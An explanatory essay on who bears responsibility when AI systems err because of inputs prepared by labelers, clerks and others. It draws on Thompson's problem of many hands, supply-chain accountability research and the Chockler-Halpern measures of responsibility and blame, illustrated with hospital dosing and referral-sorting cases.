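# Responsibility of the people who prepare inputs for AI systems

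## Input preparers and the kinds of responsibility

AI systems depend on material that people prepare. For a model that finds tumours in X-rays, some people collect the training images, others mark the tumours on them, and hospital staff enter each patient's details when the model is used. If the system does harm, the obvious candidates for blame are the developer (the organisation that built it) and the deployer (the organisation that put it to use). The responsibility of the people who prepared the inputs is harder to determine. A wrong label or an out-of-date record can lead to an injury just as a faulty program can, but the person who produced it may be a contractor on another continent or a clerk who has never heard of the system.

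*Input preparers* are the people who collect, select, label, enter, update or write the data or text that an AI system learns from or acts on. Their work passes through a *pipeline*, the sequence of people and systems that handle the data before a decision or action is produced. *Upstream* means earlier in that sequence, and *downstream* means later. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the example of a house thermostat that may use data from a national weather service, which gets its readings from thermometers that other people own and operate. The weather service is downstream of the thermometers and upstream of the house. Cobbe and colleagues note that these positions can blur because one organisation may appear at several points in the same chain.

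### Who prepares the inputs

Collectors and curators decide what goes into a dataset. For example, a company might pay a student to collect photographs of road signs around a city, and a researcher might later curate them by throwing out the blurred ones. Collecting often involves more than copying what is already on the internet. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe companies that ask workers to produce data by reading passages aloud into a microphone or by uploading selfies and pictures of rooms in their homes.

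Data labelers (also called annotators) attach categories, ratings or corrections to data so that a model can learn from them. The standard example is a worker who draws a box around every pedestrian in a street photograph, but the job now also includes writing and rating text. A Chinese-language article by 科技迷M (2026), *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took work with the data company Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might put to a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. On her second project, she rated real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. According to the article, AI companies pay professionals for such work because a computer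 can check whether a program runs, but no automatic test can tell good advertising copy from bad, so the professionals have to write the test. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which comes to about $130 each.

Clerks and analysts keep records. When a customer moves house, a clerk at the electricity company changes the address, and a billing system acts on the new one. An intelligence analyst who maintains a database of buildings does the same kind of work with far more at stake. Most such records existed long before anyone connected an AI system to them, and the people who keep them may not think their work has anything to do with AI.

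Other input preparers write a system's standing instructions, the text that a model receives at the start of every conversation and that the user normally never sees. An employee of a furniture shop might instruct the shop's chatbot to be polite and never promise a delivery date.

Finally, anyone who writes a document or web page may be preparing an input, whether or not they have AI in mind. For example, a café owner posts her opening hours, and an AI assistant reads the page and tells a customer when the café is open.

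Many people do this work without knowing it. Williams and Miceli give the example of website puzzles that check whether a visitor is human, because the visitor's answers also help train AI. They also describe Amazon delivery drivers whose vans carry cameras. The footage helps train the technology that watches the drivers, but neither their job descriptions nor the camera company's consent forms call them AI trainers. Some of the conversations Katya rated seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

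### Training data and run-time input

*When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of data. *Training data* are the examples from which developers build or adjust a model before anyone uses it. *Run-time input* is whatever the finished system reads when it makes a decision, such as a patient's record, an email or a web page. Collectors, curators and labelers mostly shape training data, while record-keepers and people who write standing instructions or documents mostly supply run-time input.

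Mistakes in training data and run-time input have different effects. If a labeler marks a cyclist as a pedestrian, that label is one of many and may change the model's behaviour slightly or not at all. If a clerk types the wrong address, bills go to the wrong house until someone corrects the entry. Correcting a record takes a moment once someone notices the error, whereas developers who find bad training data may have to train the model again. Standing instructions are an unusual kind of run-time input because one careless sentence in them can affect every conversation the system has. Santoro argues that bad data and flawed systems call for separate lines of accountability, a claim that depends on what record-keepers owe.

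The distinction between training data and the inputs to a running system depends on how the data is used, though, so one person's work can serve as both. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a company that sells hospitals a tool for examining lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The company and its hospital customers use patients' data both to train the models and to run them. A radiographer who files an X-ray under the wrong name may therefore give the system wrong information about one patient and, if the image goes into the next training set, distort a later version of the system. Web pages can also be used in both ways.

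### Five things "responsible" can mean

Much of the confusion about who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes arises because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* reproduces. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone on board, meaning that it was his duty. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to AI and distinguish causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Having to answer to an inspector or a regulator should be listed separately as a fifth kind.

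In a long pipeline, the five can easily fall on five different parties. In an invented case, a temporary clerk on her second day at a hospital enters a patient's weight into the computer from a paper form that lists it as 154 pounds. The box on the screen is labeled only "weight", and nobody has told her that the software reads the number as kilograms. A dosing system then sets a pump to deliver 18 units of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, per kilogram per hour. The patient weighs 70 kilograms and should receive 1,260 units an hour, but the pump delivers 2,772 and the patient bleeds.

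Slips of this sort are real enough. Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, analysed 1,291 reports that Pennsylvania hospitals and clinics filed between December 2008 and November 2015. Staff had confused pounds with kilograms in 300 of them. The error reached the patient in 966 and did harm in 11. (In the cases they describe it was nurses, doctors and pharmacists who got the weight wrong. The clerk is an invention.)

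The clerk was *causally responsible* for the overdose, though she was not its only cause. Porter and colleagues count someone as causally responsible if their action was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Here the set includes the wrong number she typed, a program that multiplies whatever it receives, the absence of a warning and a nurse who started the pump. Without the wrong number, the other conditions would not have produced an overdose. The dosing system is also a cause by this test, but Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have only tasks, not duties or blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

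*Being blameworthy* means deserving moral criticism for what one did or failed to do. Suppose a ward manager had switched off a warning that compares each new weight with the last one on file, because it slowed down admissions. She knew the warning had caught two mix-ups between pounds and kilograms the month before. Most people would blame her much more than the clerk.

*Being liable* means having a legal obligation to pay for harm or repair it. In countries with an English-style legal system, the usual route is a claim in negligence. The patient has to show that someone owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty covers. The manager's conduct probably meets that description, but the hospital would normally pay, because an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work. Lawyers call this vicarious liability,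 and it applies even if the employer did nothing wrong. A manufacturer's strict liability for a defective product doesn't depend on fault either.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes *being accountable* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. In the hospital, the forum might be a health inspectorate and the actor the chief pharmacist, who was on holiday when the patient was admitted. She would have to give an account even if she had done nothing wrong. Philosophers sometimes use "accountability" differently. Porter and colleagues, for example, use "moral accountability" to mean deserving resentment or blame.

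*Having an oversight duty* means being obliged to check, report, correct or stop something before it does harm. The hospital's rules might require the ward pharmacist to verify every new patient's weight within 24 hours. If the bleeding began in the third hour, she had the duty but had not yet failed in it. *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing needs of children* (2011) describes a children's hospital that had to write rules of this kind. Its dosing software relied heavily on weight, but nurses recorded the current weight in a separate system, so the hospital had to decide what counted as the patient's weight and who would update it during a stay.

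### When someone deserves blame

Blameworthiness has the most demanding conditions of the five. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that philosophers usually name two conditions, that the person had enough control over the action and that they knew enough about what they were doing. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have been a cause of the outcome and must have fallen short of a duty or the ordinary standard of care. The ward manager meets all four conditions, whereas the clerk was a cause of the outcome but arguably meets none of the other three.

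Contribution is in one way the least demanding of these, since a small part in the outcome can be enough, but when a great many people each play a small part, it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible (the problem of many hands). Some philosophers would drop contribution altogether. On this view, if two clerks are equally careless with the same number and a nurse catches only one of the errors, both clerks deserve the same blame, because blame depends on what was going on in the person, and neither clerk controlled whether the nurse was alert. In the Pennsylvania figures, 325 of the 1,291 reported errors never reached a patient, which shows how often this kind of luck occurs.

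Porter and colleagues count it as knowledge if the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, even without knowing it would follow. Two cases in Bailey and colleagues differ in how foreseeable the error was. In one, an emergency nurse weighed a patient twice, got 62 kilograms both times and set the heparin dose accordingly. She later stood on the scale herself and discovered it was wrong by 10 kilograms. It's hard to see what else she should have known at the time. In the other, a mother remarked that 21.7 kilograms didn't seem right for her child, who actually weighed 39.8. Her remark gave staff a reason to doubt the number, but they recorded it anyway.

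A person has control if they could realistically have done something else. Duress removes control, and working conditions can reduce it. In emergency departments, for example, some patients are too ill to be weighed, and some wards have no scale that can weigh a person lying down. If the software also requires a weight before it will proceed, an estimate may be the best anyone can offer. Porter and colleagues treat such questions as matters of degree, and a person can be partly at fault.

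In judging a breach, it matters whether the duty was reasonable. Porter and colleagues say that a duty assigned to a role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support the person has, and not conflict with their other duties. An instruction to "ensure data quality" fails most of these criteria when given to a temp with a queue at her desk. A case from Pennsylvania is harder to judge. A nurse mistakenly changed a premature baby's weight from 0.58 kilograms to 6 and corrected it within the same minute, but the pharmacy prepared a dose of potassium chloride from the wrong weight. The baby's heart slowed dangerously, and staff resuscitated the baby. The nurse met her duty if she had reason to think that correcting the entry would correct the order, but not if the rules told her to telephone the pharmacy after any change of weight.

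People can deserve blame for mere carelessness, so intent is not one of the conditions, but it makes them more blameworthy. Suppose one clerk types 154 by accident, another makes the number up because she can't be bothered to look for the form, and a third enters it because she wants the patient to bleed. The pump runs at the same speed in all three cases, but criminal law treats them very differently. It generally requires a mental element as well as the prohibited act. Porter and colleagues list intention, recklessness and knowledge as the usual forms, but note that many regulatory offences require no mental element. Intent also matters when people write what an AI system reads. A café owner who forgets to change her opening hours for the holidays and a rival who posts a false notice that she has closed down both mislead the assistant and its user, but the rival is more to blame because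 he does so deliberately.

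## The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He pointed out that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually avoided this difficulty by blaming whoever was at the top or the government as a whole. Thompson thought both habits distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking whether each official had helped cause the outcome and had acted voluntarily.

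### From government to machine learning

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were making it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revisits her argument and extends it to machine learning. Many hands was one of the four barriers to accountability she described. Another was the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were natural hazards that programmers could not prevent. People also blamed the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Finally, software companies claimed ownership of their products while denying responsibility, in their licence terms, for what the products did.

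Nissenbaum found many hands at several levels. Nobody in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts of a program, the program relies on other companies' programs, and all of it runs on hardware that may be faulty. A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s by giving them massive overdoses. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, mentions two software errors, a failed microswitch and fewer safety features than in earlier models. With several things having gone wrong, everyone involved could tell themselves that their own part was small.

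Machine learning adds more people, many of whom prepare inputs. Cooper and colleagues describe a process in which some people collect and select a dataset, others choose a type of model, others train it repeatedly and keep the version that scores best, and others monitor it once customers are using it. A developer may also start from another company's trained model, which has its own long list of contributors. Bias introduced by the choice of data can grow at later stages.

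Machine learning also makes the "bug" a better excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, just as its makers promised. When it misses a tumour, the makers can reply that they always expected it to be wrong 6% of the time. If the real cause was a batch of badly labeled photographs, nobody has much reason to look for it.

It may still be possible to make someone answer for the missed tumour. Cooper and colleagues draw on Bovens's account of actors and forums to identify four things that any such arrangement has to settle: who must answer, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The person who must answer could be a company officer who is simply well placed to explain what happened. A regulator can therefore decide in advance who will answer for a system, whether or not anyone later turns out to deserve blame. But it can't question contributors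 it doesn't know about, and it may struggle to say what a contributor should answer for if nobody can tell which stage produced the error.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

An invented case shows how it can become unclear who is to blame when many people contribute to a system. A hospital used software to sort letters from family doctors into urgent and routine. The developer had paid a labeling firm to mark 40,000 old letters, and a manager at the firm wrote a four-page guide for her staff. Some of the letters contained "2WW", which British doctors write for "two-week wait", the fast route for patients who may have cancer. The guide didn't mention the abbreviation, though any hospital booking clerk could have explained it in ten minutes. Sixty labelers, none of whom had worked in a British hospital, marked many of those letters routine. The developer tested the software against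 a sample of the same labels, found that it agreed with them 96% of the time, and sold it. A woman with bowel cancer then waited five months for an appointment.

The argument that nobody is to blame goes like this:

1. Whatever else blame requires, a person is to blame for an outcome only if they contributed to it, knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control to do otherwise.
2. In a pipeline, no one person has contribution, knowledge and control together.
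3. So nobody is to blame for the outcome, although people could have avoided it.

The case seems to fit the problem of many hands. The labelers contributed to the delay but didn't know what "2WW" meant. The booking clerk knew what it meant but never saw the training data. The developer's head of data could have changed the guide or the test but didn't know anything was wrong with them.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts conditions much like these, but he thinks we let people off too easily on all three. On causation, a labeler might say that if she had turned down the job, someone else would have put the same label on the same letter. The trouble with this excuse is that everybody else could use it too, and then nobody would have caused anything. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been about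 to do the same thing. (How much difference a single label makes is another matter, and the answer may be very little.)

On knowledge, Thompson requires only that an executive should have known that this kind of mistake was likely. The manager at the labeling firm may never have heard of "2WW", but she almost certainly noticed that doctors' letters are full of abbreviations.

As for control, officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. Thompson's example is the regulators of deep-water oil drilling, who may have had to let the companies drill but had the authority to make them spend more on safety. Likewise, the manager may have had to take the contract at the price offered, but she could have asked the developer for a list of abbreviations.

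If Thompson is right, the manager meets all three conditions, so the argument fails in this case. Determining whether anyone meets them in another pipeline requires examining that pipeline. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) similarly criticize as "too quick" the conclusion of some philosophers that individual responsibility must fall short when people act jointly.

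Some pipelines do fit the argument, though. Suppose the manager had asked for a list and the developer had none to give, because it had bought the letters from a broker and had no hospital customers yet. Preventing the delay would then have required the labelers to report the letters that puzzled them, the manager to pass the reports on, and the developer to find a booking clerk. They could have prevented it together, but none of them could have done so alone.

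The problem of many hands differs from two related problems. The first is the problem of many causes, which Reinhart distinguishes from many hands in *The many-hands and many-causes problems*. In these cases, a complicated project does harm through a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. If nobody could reasonably have anticipated the combination, the harm was an accident, and it isn't puzzling that no one is to blame. The second is the "responsibility gap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* attributes to Andreas Matthias the view that the less people can control a complex machine, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. That gap could open even if one person had built the whole machine, whereas the difficulty with many hands is that different people hold the knowledge and the power.

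### Answers to the argument

Even if nobody is to blame for the five-month delay, somebody may be to blame for something smaller. Thompson recommends describing outcomes more narrowly. It may be hard to find anyone who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but several people may be responsible for the failure to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the letter case, the manager is to blame for writing a guide without finding out what the abbreviations meant. A labeler who saw "2WW" on forty letters might be slightly to blame for never asking about it, if she had anyone to ask.

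Thompson himself raises the best objection to this answer, which is that even after we have blamed everyone for exactly what they did, the harm still seems much bigger than all their faults combined. A thin guide and some unasked questions seem like small faults compared with a woman's lost chance of early treatment.

It isn't obvious that individual shares of blame should add up to match the harm. Two people who together push a car off a cliff may each be fully to blame for the wreck. Some of the mismatch between small faults and a large harm is also bad luck, since an equally thin guide for sorting a shop's emails would have hurt nobody. But the objection does show why people, particularly those who were hurt, can find it evasive to assign only small portions of blame after a disaster.

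Another answer is to blame the people who divided up the work. Somebody decided that the labelers would never speak to a hospital and that the developer would test the software against the labelers' own answers. Thompson argues that people who have the knowledge and power to change a defective structure, but fail to do so, can be responsible for the resulting harm, even if it is very large. This answer looks strong for data work, because whoever divides up the tasks largely determines what everyone else can find out.

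The objection is that many people may have shaped the design too. An organisation's structure often results from decisions made over many years by different people, some of whom have left. There may have been nobody who both noticed the defect and had the power to fix it. Thompson accepts this and proposes that an investigation work out which failures were individual and which were structural, then name particular people who must monitor the structure and get it changed. If they fail, we'll know whom to blame next time. He notes the irony that this solution to the problem of many hands creates more hands. He also wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two requirements conflict, since the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation.

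Thompson warns against fixing the structure without also examining individual responsibility, using the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example. The ten members of the commission interviewed hundreds of people and produced a 567-page report, but they chose not to assign individual blame. One of the co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson finds the decision understandable but thinks it had a serious drawback, because an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for the next person in the job. An inquiry into the letter case that found only "insufficient communication between teams" would have the same weakness, because the next manager could not learn from it that asking was her responsibility.

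A further possibility is that the organisation itself is to blame. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) uses the term "autonomy thesis" for the view that a group can be morally responsible for a harm even if its members are not, or not to the same degree. This view is attractive because nobody has to pick on a junior employee, and because an organisation has more money to pay compensation and more ability to reform itself than any of its staff. Thompson adds that we can fine or condemn an organisation without first deciding whether it is a moral agent.

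But the consequences of blaming a group still fall on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the worry that this is unjust to members who did nothing to cause the harm. Thompson also worries about how it treats the guilty, because if we hold only the organisation responsible, we treat all its members as equally blameworthy or excuse them all. If the organisation is fined, the labelers might lose their jobs while the head of data moves to another company. A more basic problem for AI is that the pipeline may not be an organisation at all. The labeling firm, the developer and the hospital have no common leadership and no way to make decisions together, so there may be no group to blame.

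Iris Marion Young (2005) designed her answer for situations like that. Her example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from a US importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which hired factories and also sent some work to people's homes. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. When conditions in a factory are terrible, the owner can say, often with some truth, that the prices his customers pay leave him no choice, and the customers can say that they don't own the factory.

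Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It assigns blame for past harm to the person who caused it voluntarily and knowingly, which tends to clear everyone else. She wants to keep it for cases it fits, such as a manager who has workers beaten. For injustice arising from the normal working of a whole system, she adds a social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to the system shares a duty to help change it. The duty is mainly about the future and doesn't imply guilt. Young draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill for the idea that people who can do more have greater obligations. In the letter case, the developer could pay for a trial with hospital staff, the manager could set up a way for labelers to report puzzling letters, and a labeler could use it.

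*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises the objection that Young's model leads us to play down culpability. Its example is the American electorate, which in effect voted to continue the war in Iraq when it re-elected George W. Bush. Likewise, a company that had ignored its labelers' complaints for years might welcome the idea that everyone shares a duty to improve the system, because it draws attention away from the company's own fault. Shared duties are also easy to leave to other people, which is why Thompson wants to name an overseer. Perhaps the model's biggest limitation is its scope. Young is writing about structural injustice, meaning social processes that put large categories of people under threat of domination or deprivation. That might describe the working lives of some data labelers, but not one misunderstood abbreviation. Her model better explains what companies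 owe the people who prepare their data than who should answer when the data are wrong.

### What supply chains add

Most of these answers work better inside a single organisation, where someone has the authority to change how people work. AI systems increasingly come from supply chains, in which separate companies provide the data, the labels, the model, the computers and the finished product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that typically nobody controls the whole chain. The companies may not have decided to work together, or even know of each other, and the chain can change from one use to the next. For example, when one company's service detects a face in a video, it may trigger a second company's service to identify the person, and the result may trigger a third company's alarm. If the first service finds no face, the other companies are not involved.

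Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a participant in the chain can't see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. In the letter case, the labeling firm knows the developer and might know that the developer sells to hospitals. It may well not know which hospitals, or what happens to a patient whose letter goes into the routine pile. The hospital may not know that the labeling firm exists.

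The horizon makes it less likely that anyone will have all three of contribution, knowledge and control. To assess a system's risks properly, someone needs to know both how it was made and how it will be used. Cobbe and colleagues say that often no participant knows enough about both or has enough control over them. The horizon also makes it harder to keep useful records, because a firm that doesn't know whom it may have to answer to can't easily tell what information to keep.

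How far this excuses anyone depends on why they can't see further along the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues argue that large AI providers arrange their supply chains to keep commercial control and reduce their legal exposure, partly by outsourcing data labeling to countries with weaker privacy and labor protections. By Thompson's rule, ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, so a company that has arranged not to know how its data were labeled has a much weaker excuse than the labelers, who had no say in the arrangement. Cobbe and colleagues also discuss ways to make more of the chain visible, such as tracking data as they pass between companies or requiring AI services to find out who their customers are and what they want to do. They are cautious about how much these would reveal, since checks on customers show only a step or two of the chain.

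Even where people could see further along the supply chain, they may not think it is their job to look. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI, including employees of eight companies, researchers at three universities and contributors to open-source projects. Many readily agreed that AI could do harm but thought somebody else was responsible for dealing with it, usually somebody at a different point in the chain.

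An engineer who had put together a machine translation demo said that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. He also didn't take full responsibility for the software framework he was using, because he hadn't built it. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Others said that nobody had given them time for such questions or that assessing ethics was not their role. To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer seemed to be stating what he took to be facts rather than making excuses.

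Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. This works well for code, but it causes problems when engineers treat the people whose work comes before and after theirs in the same way. One student was building software to detect cancer from X-rays and didn't have the technical knowledge to understand how the images had been gathered. "I don't know what the X-ray machine looks like," he said. Better documentation might not have helped him much, because he would have had trouble interpreting it.

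Interviews like these can show how much control engineers believe they have, but not how much they actually have. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited some participants through existing contacts. But several stories suggest that people had more influence than the phrase "not my role" implies. One participant's team removed parts of a tool that would have made it too easy to turn software for finding faces into software for identifying people. Users could still have trained such a system themselves, but with more work.

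The only woman in the sample said that a client had asked her team to track the actions of garment workers on video, and had described the project as "object tracking". She looked through the footage and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record a worker taking a break as doing nothing. Nobody on her team much wanted to do the project, so they kept putting it off until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person who had inspected the data. If so, the person who handled the inputs was best placed to see what was wrong with the project, and even she, a skilled engineer, had no better way to object than to work slowly.

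Widder and Nafus propose three options. Companies could keep working modularly but attach to each model documents that everyone who handles it can add to. They could also strengthen the links between companies, for instance by having customers ask whether the people who labeled the data received a decent wage. Or they could give up modularity and build systems slowly, together with the people who will use them. Adding to a document is the easiest option, but Widder and Nafus expect the documents to leave out what people are reluctant to put in writing. If booking clerks had helped build the letter-sorting software, they would have caught "2WW" in the first week, but the software would have cost more and been harder to sell elsewhere.

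When an AI system causes harm, finding the fault is harder than in an ordinary supply chain, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) explains. If a car's brakes fail, an investigator can remove and inspect them. AI supply chains lack the clean separation between parts that makes this possible. Engineers still divide up the work as if the parts were independent, but errors pass freely between them.

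Responsibility can be hard to assign partly because the same result can have many causes. A spreadsheet total of 12 might come from 7 and 5 or from 9 and 3, and you can't work out which from the total alone. Similarly, a letter might be in the routine pile because of the labels, the model, a poor scan or the doctor's handwriting. When one AI system's output becomes another's input, the number of possible causes grows.

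Hopkins and colleagues also point to feedback loops, in which downstream results go back upstream. In their example, a criminal clones a bank customer's voice and telephones the bank more often than the customer does. In time, the bank's system might treat the clone as genuine and the customer as the fake. In the letter case, the developer might collect the sorted letters from its hospital customers and train the next version on them. That version would learn its predecessor's mistakes as well as the labelers', so correcting the original labels would no longer be enough to fix the system.

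Few companies keep good records across the chain. An update to a model or training dataset can introduce errors into a product without the company that uses it knowing, and the company may be unable to undo the update. The company then blames its supplier, and the supplier blames how the company set up the product. Hopkins and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which an injured person may go from one support line to another without finding anyone who will help.

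Their account uses stylised examples to analyse how supply chains work, so it doesn't show how often investigators fail to find a fault. Cooper and colleagues are more optimistic and describe tracing harm through a chain of models as a technical challenge that people can address. They recommend auditing each stage separately instead of waiting to test the finished system. In the letter case, an auditor who gave fifty of the labeled letters to a booking clerk would probably have found the error before training began. Hopkins and colleagues agree that the difficulty isn't inevitable, since people built these supply chains and could build them differently.

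They also distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. In a supply chain, different parties may have to do each of these. The hospital can immediately stop using the software and give the woman an appointment, but only the developer can retrain the model. To do that properly, the developer needs to know which letters the labelers found confusing, and the labeling firm may have deleted the labelers' notes when the contract ended.

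## How much one person's input changes the outcome

The sixty labelers in the letter case marked about 670 letters each. If any one of them had marked all of hers correctly, the woman with bowel cancer would probably have waited just as long. The same is not true of the manager who wrote the guide. The labelers and the manager all contributed to the delay, but not equally, so dividing responsibility between them requires a way to compare their contributions.

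### Measuring a contribution

The obvious test of a person's influence, whether the outcome would have happened without them, fails when more people act than the outcome needs. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single voter changed the result, so the test implies that nobody caused the victory.

*Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a way round this. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before one person's act alone decided the result, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one more voter could change the result by switching too, so each voter scores 1/6. In an actual 6–5 vote, each of the six on the winning side scores 1, and the five on the losing side score 0 because they didn't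 cause the victory.

Labeling firms can use votes too, with three labelers reading each letter separately and the majority deciding. If all three mark an urgent letter as routine, one labeler's answer would matter only if one of the others had got it right, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. If only two get it wrong, either could have prevented the error alone, so each of those two scores 1. If a checker then reviews the wrong label and lets it through, she scores 1 because she could have stopped the error alone, and the labelers' scores don't change.

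| What happened | Each labeler who was wrong | Checker | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong, no checker | 1/2 | – | 1.5 |
| Two wrong, no checker | 1 | – | 2 |
| Three wrong, checker misses it | 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Two wrong, checker misses it | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Halpern writes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the measure always lies between 0 and 1 but "does not act like probability at all". A labeler therefore can't lower her score by pointing out that the checker also missed the error.

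Strangely, someone who prepares inputs can reduce her degree of responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern measure it, by pointing out that both her colleagues made the same mistake. Thompson would object, since he doesn't accept "someone else would have done it anyway" as an excuse. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. They also point out that a voter on the winning side scores 1 whether the result was 1–0 or 100–99, even though in the second case 99 other people voted the same way.

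The score also depends on whether it is calculated for a label or a person. Suppose each of the sixty labelers wrongly marked five letters containing "2WW", 300 in all, and the software would have learned to treat such letters as urgent if fewer than 200 had been wrong. Someone would have to correct 100 other labels before correcting one more could change the outcome, so each label scores 1/101. Each labeler scores 1/21, because only 20 of her colleagues would have to correct their five labels before correcting hers could change the outcome. The manager scores 1, because she could have prevented all 300 errors with one sentence in the guide.

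A score of 1 may be more useful for preventing failures than for judging who was responsible for them. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to find weak points in computer systems, because if a component with a score of 1 fails, nothing else would make up for it. A labeling firm could use the same calculation to find where to add a second check.

### Allowing for what people believed

Degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should expect to bear, averaged over the situations she thought possible before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought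 he was as likely as anyone else to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose a labeler in the unanimous case knows the letter isn't routine but labels it routine anyway, expecting the other two to do the same. She believes the checker catches 95% of errors. In the 5% of cases it misses, she expects to score 1/2, so her degree of blame is 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025. If she had thought there was only one chance in ten that the label was wrong, her degree of blame would be 0.0025.

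That seems lenient towards someone who cut a corner on a cancer referral. One remedy is to ask what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, his degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that his degree of blame is high because the danger was well documented and he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, if the labeling firm had told its staff that the checker looked at only one letter in five, the labeler should have expected at least 80% of errors to get through. Her degree of blame would then be at least 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4.

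The two measures differ most clearly in the heparin case. The clerk who typed 154 and the ward manager who switched off the warning both score 1 for the overdose. The clerk's degree of blame is close to 0 because she had no idea that anything could go wrong, while the manager's is higher because she knew that such mix-ups happened.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. A labeler who mislabeled the letter out of spite, hoping that the checker would miss it, would also score 0.025 if she held the same beliefs. The number helps show how reliance on a safeguard affects blame, but it is not a complete moral judgement.

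### Slips, instructions and records

Majority voting works well against individual mistakes. If each of three labelers gets one letter in ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.001, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five labelers, this falls to 0.9%.

A bad instruction is different because it misleads everyone at once. If the guide leaves out "2WW", every labeler will get the letter wrong, whether there are three or fifty. Suppose the guide misleads everyone about 5% of the letters and the labelers make independent slips on the rest. A majority of three then gets 7.7% of letters wrong, and a majority of five gets 5.8% wrong. Hiring more labelers can't bring the error rate below 5%, but the manager could eliminate that 5% by talking to a booking clerk.

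Voting can also lead people to rely on each other too much. A checker who knows the 2.8% figure might approve a batch without reading it. Her degree of blame for any one letter would be 0.028, about the same as for the labeler who clicked the wrong button because she trusted the checker. Both scores are low because each person relied on the other, and nobody has read the letter properly. Over 40,000 letters, an error rate of 2.8% means 1,120 wrong labels, so calculating blame one letter at a time greatly understates the blame for a policy of not reading them.

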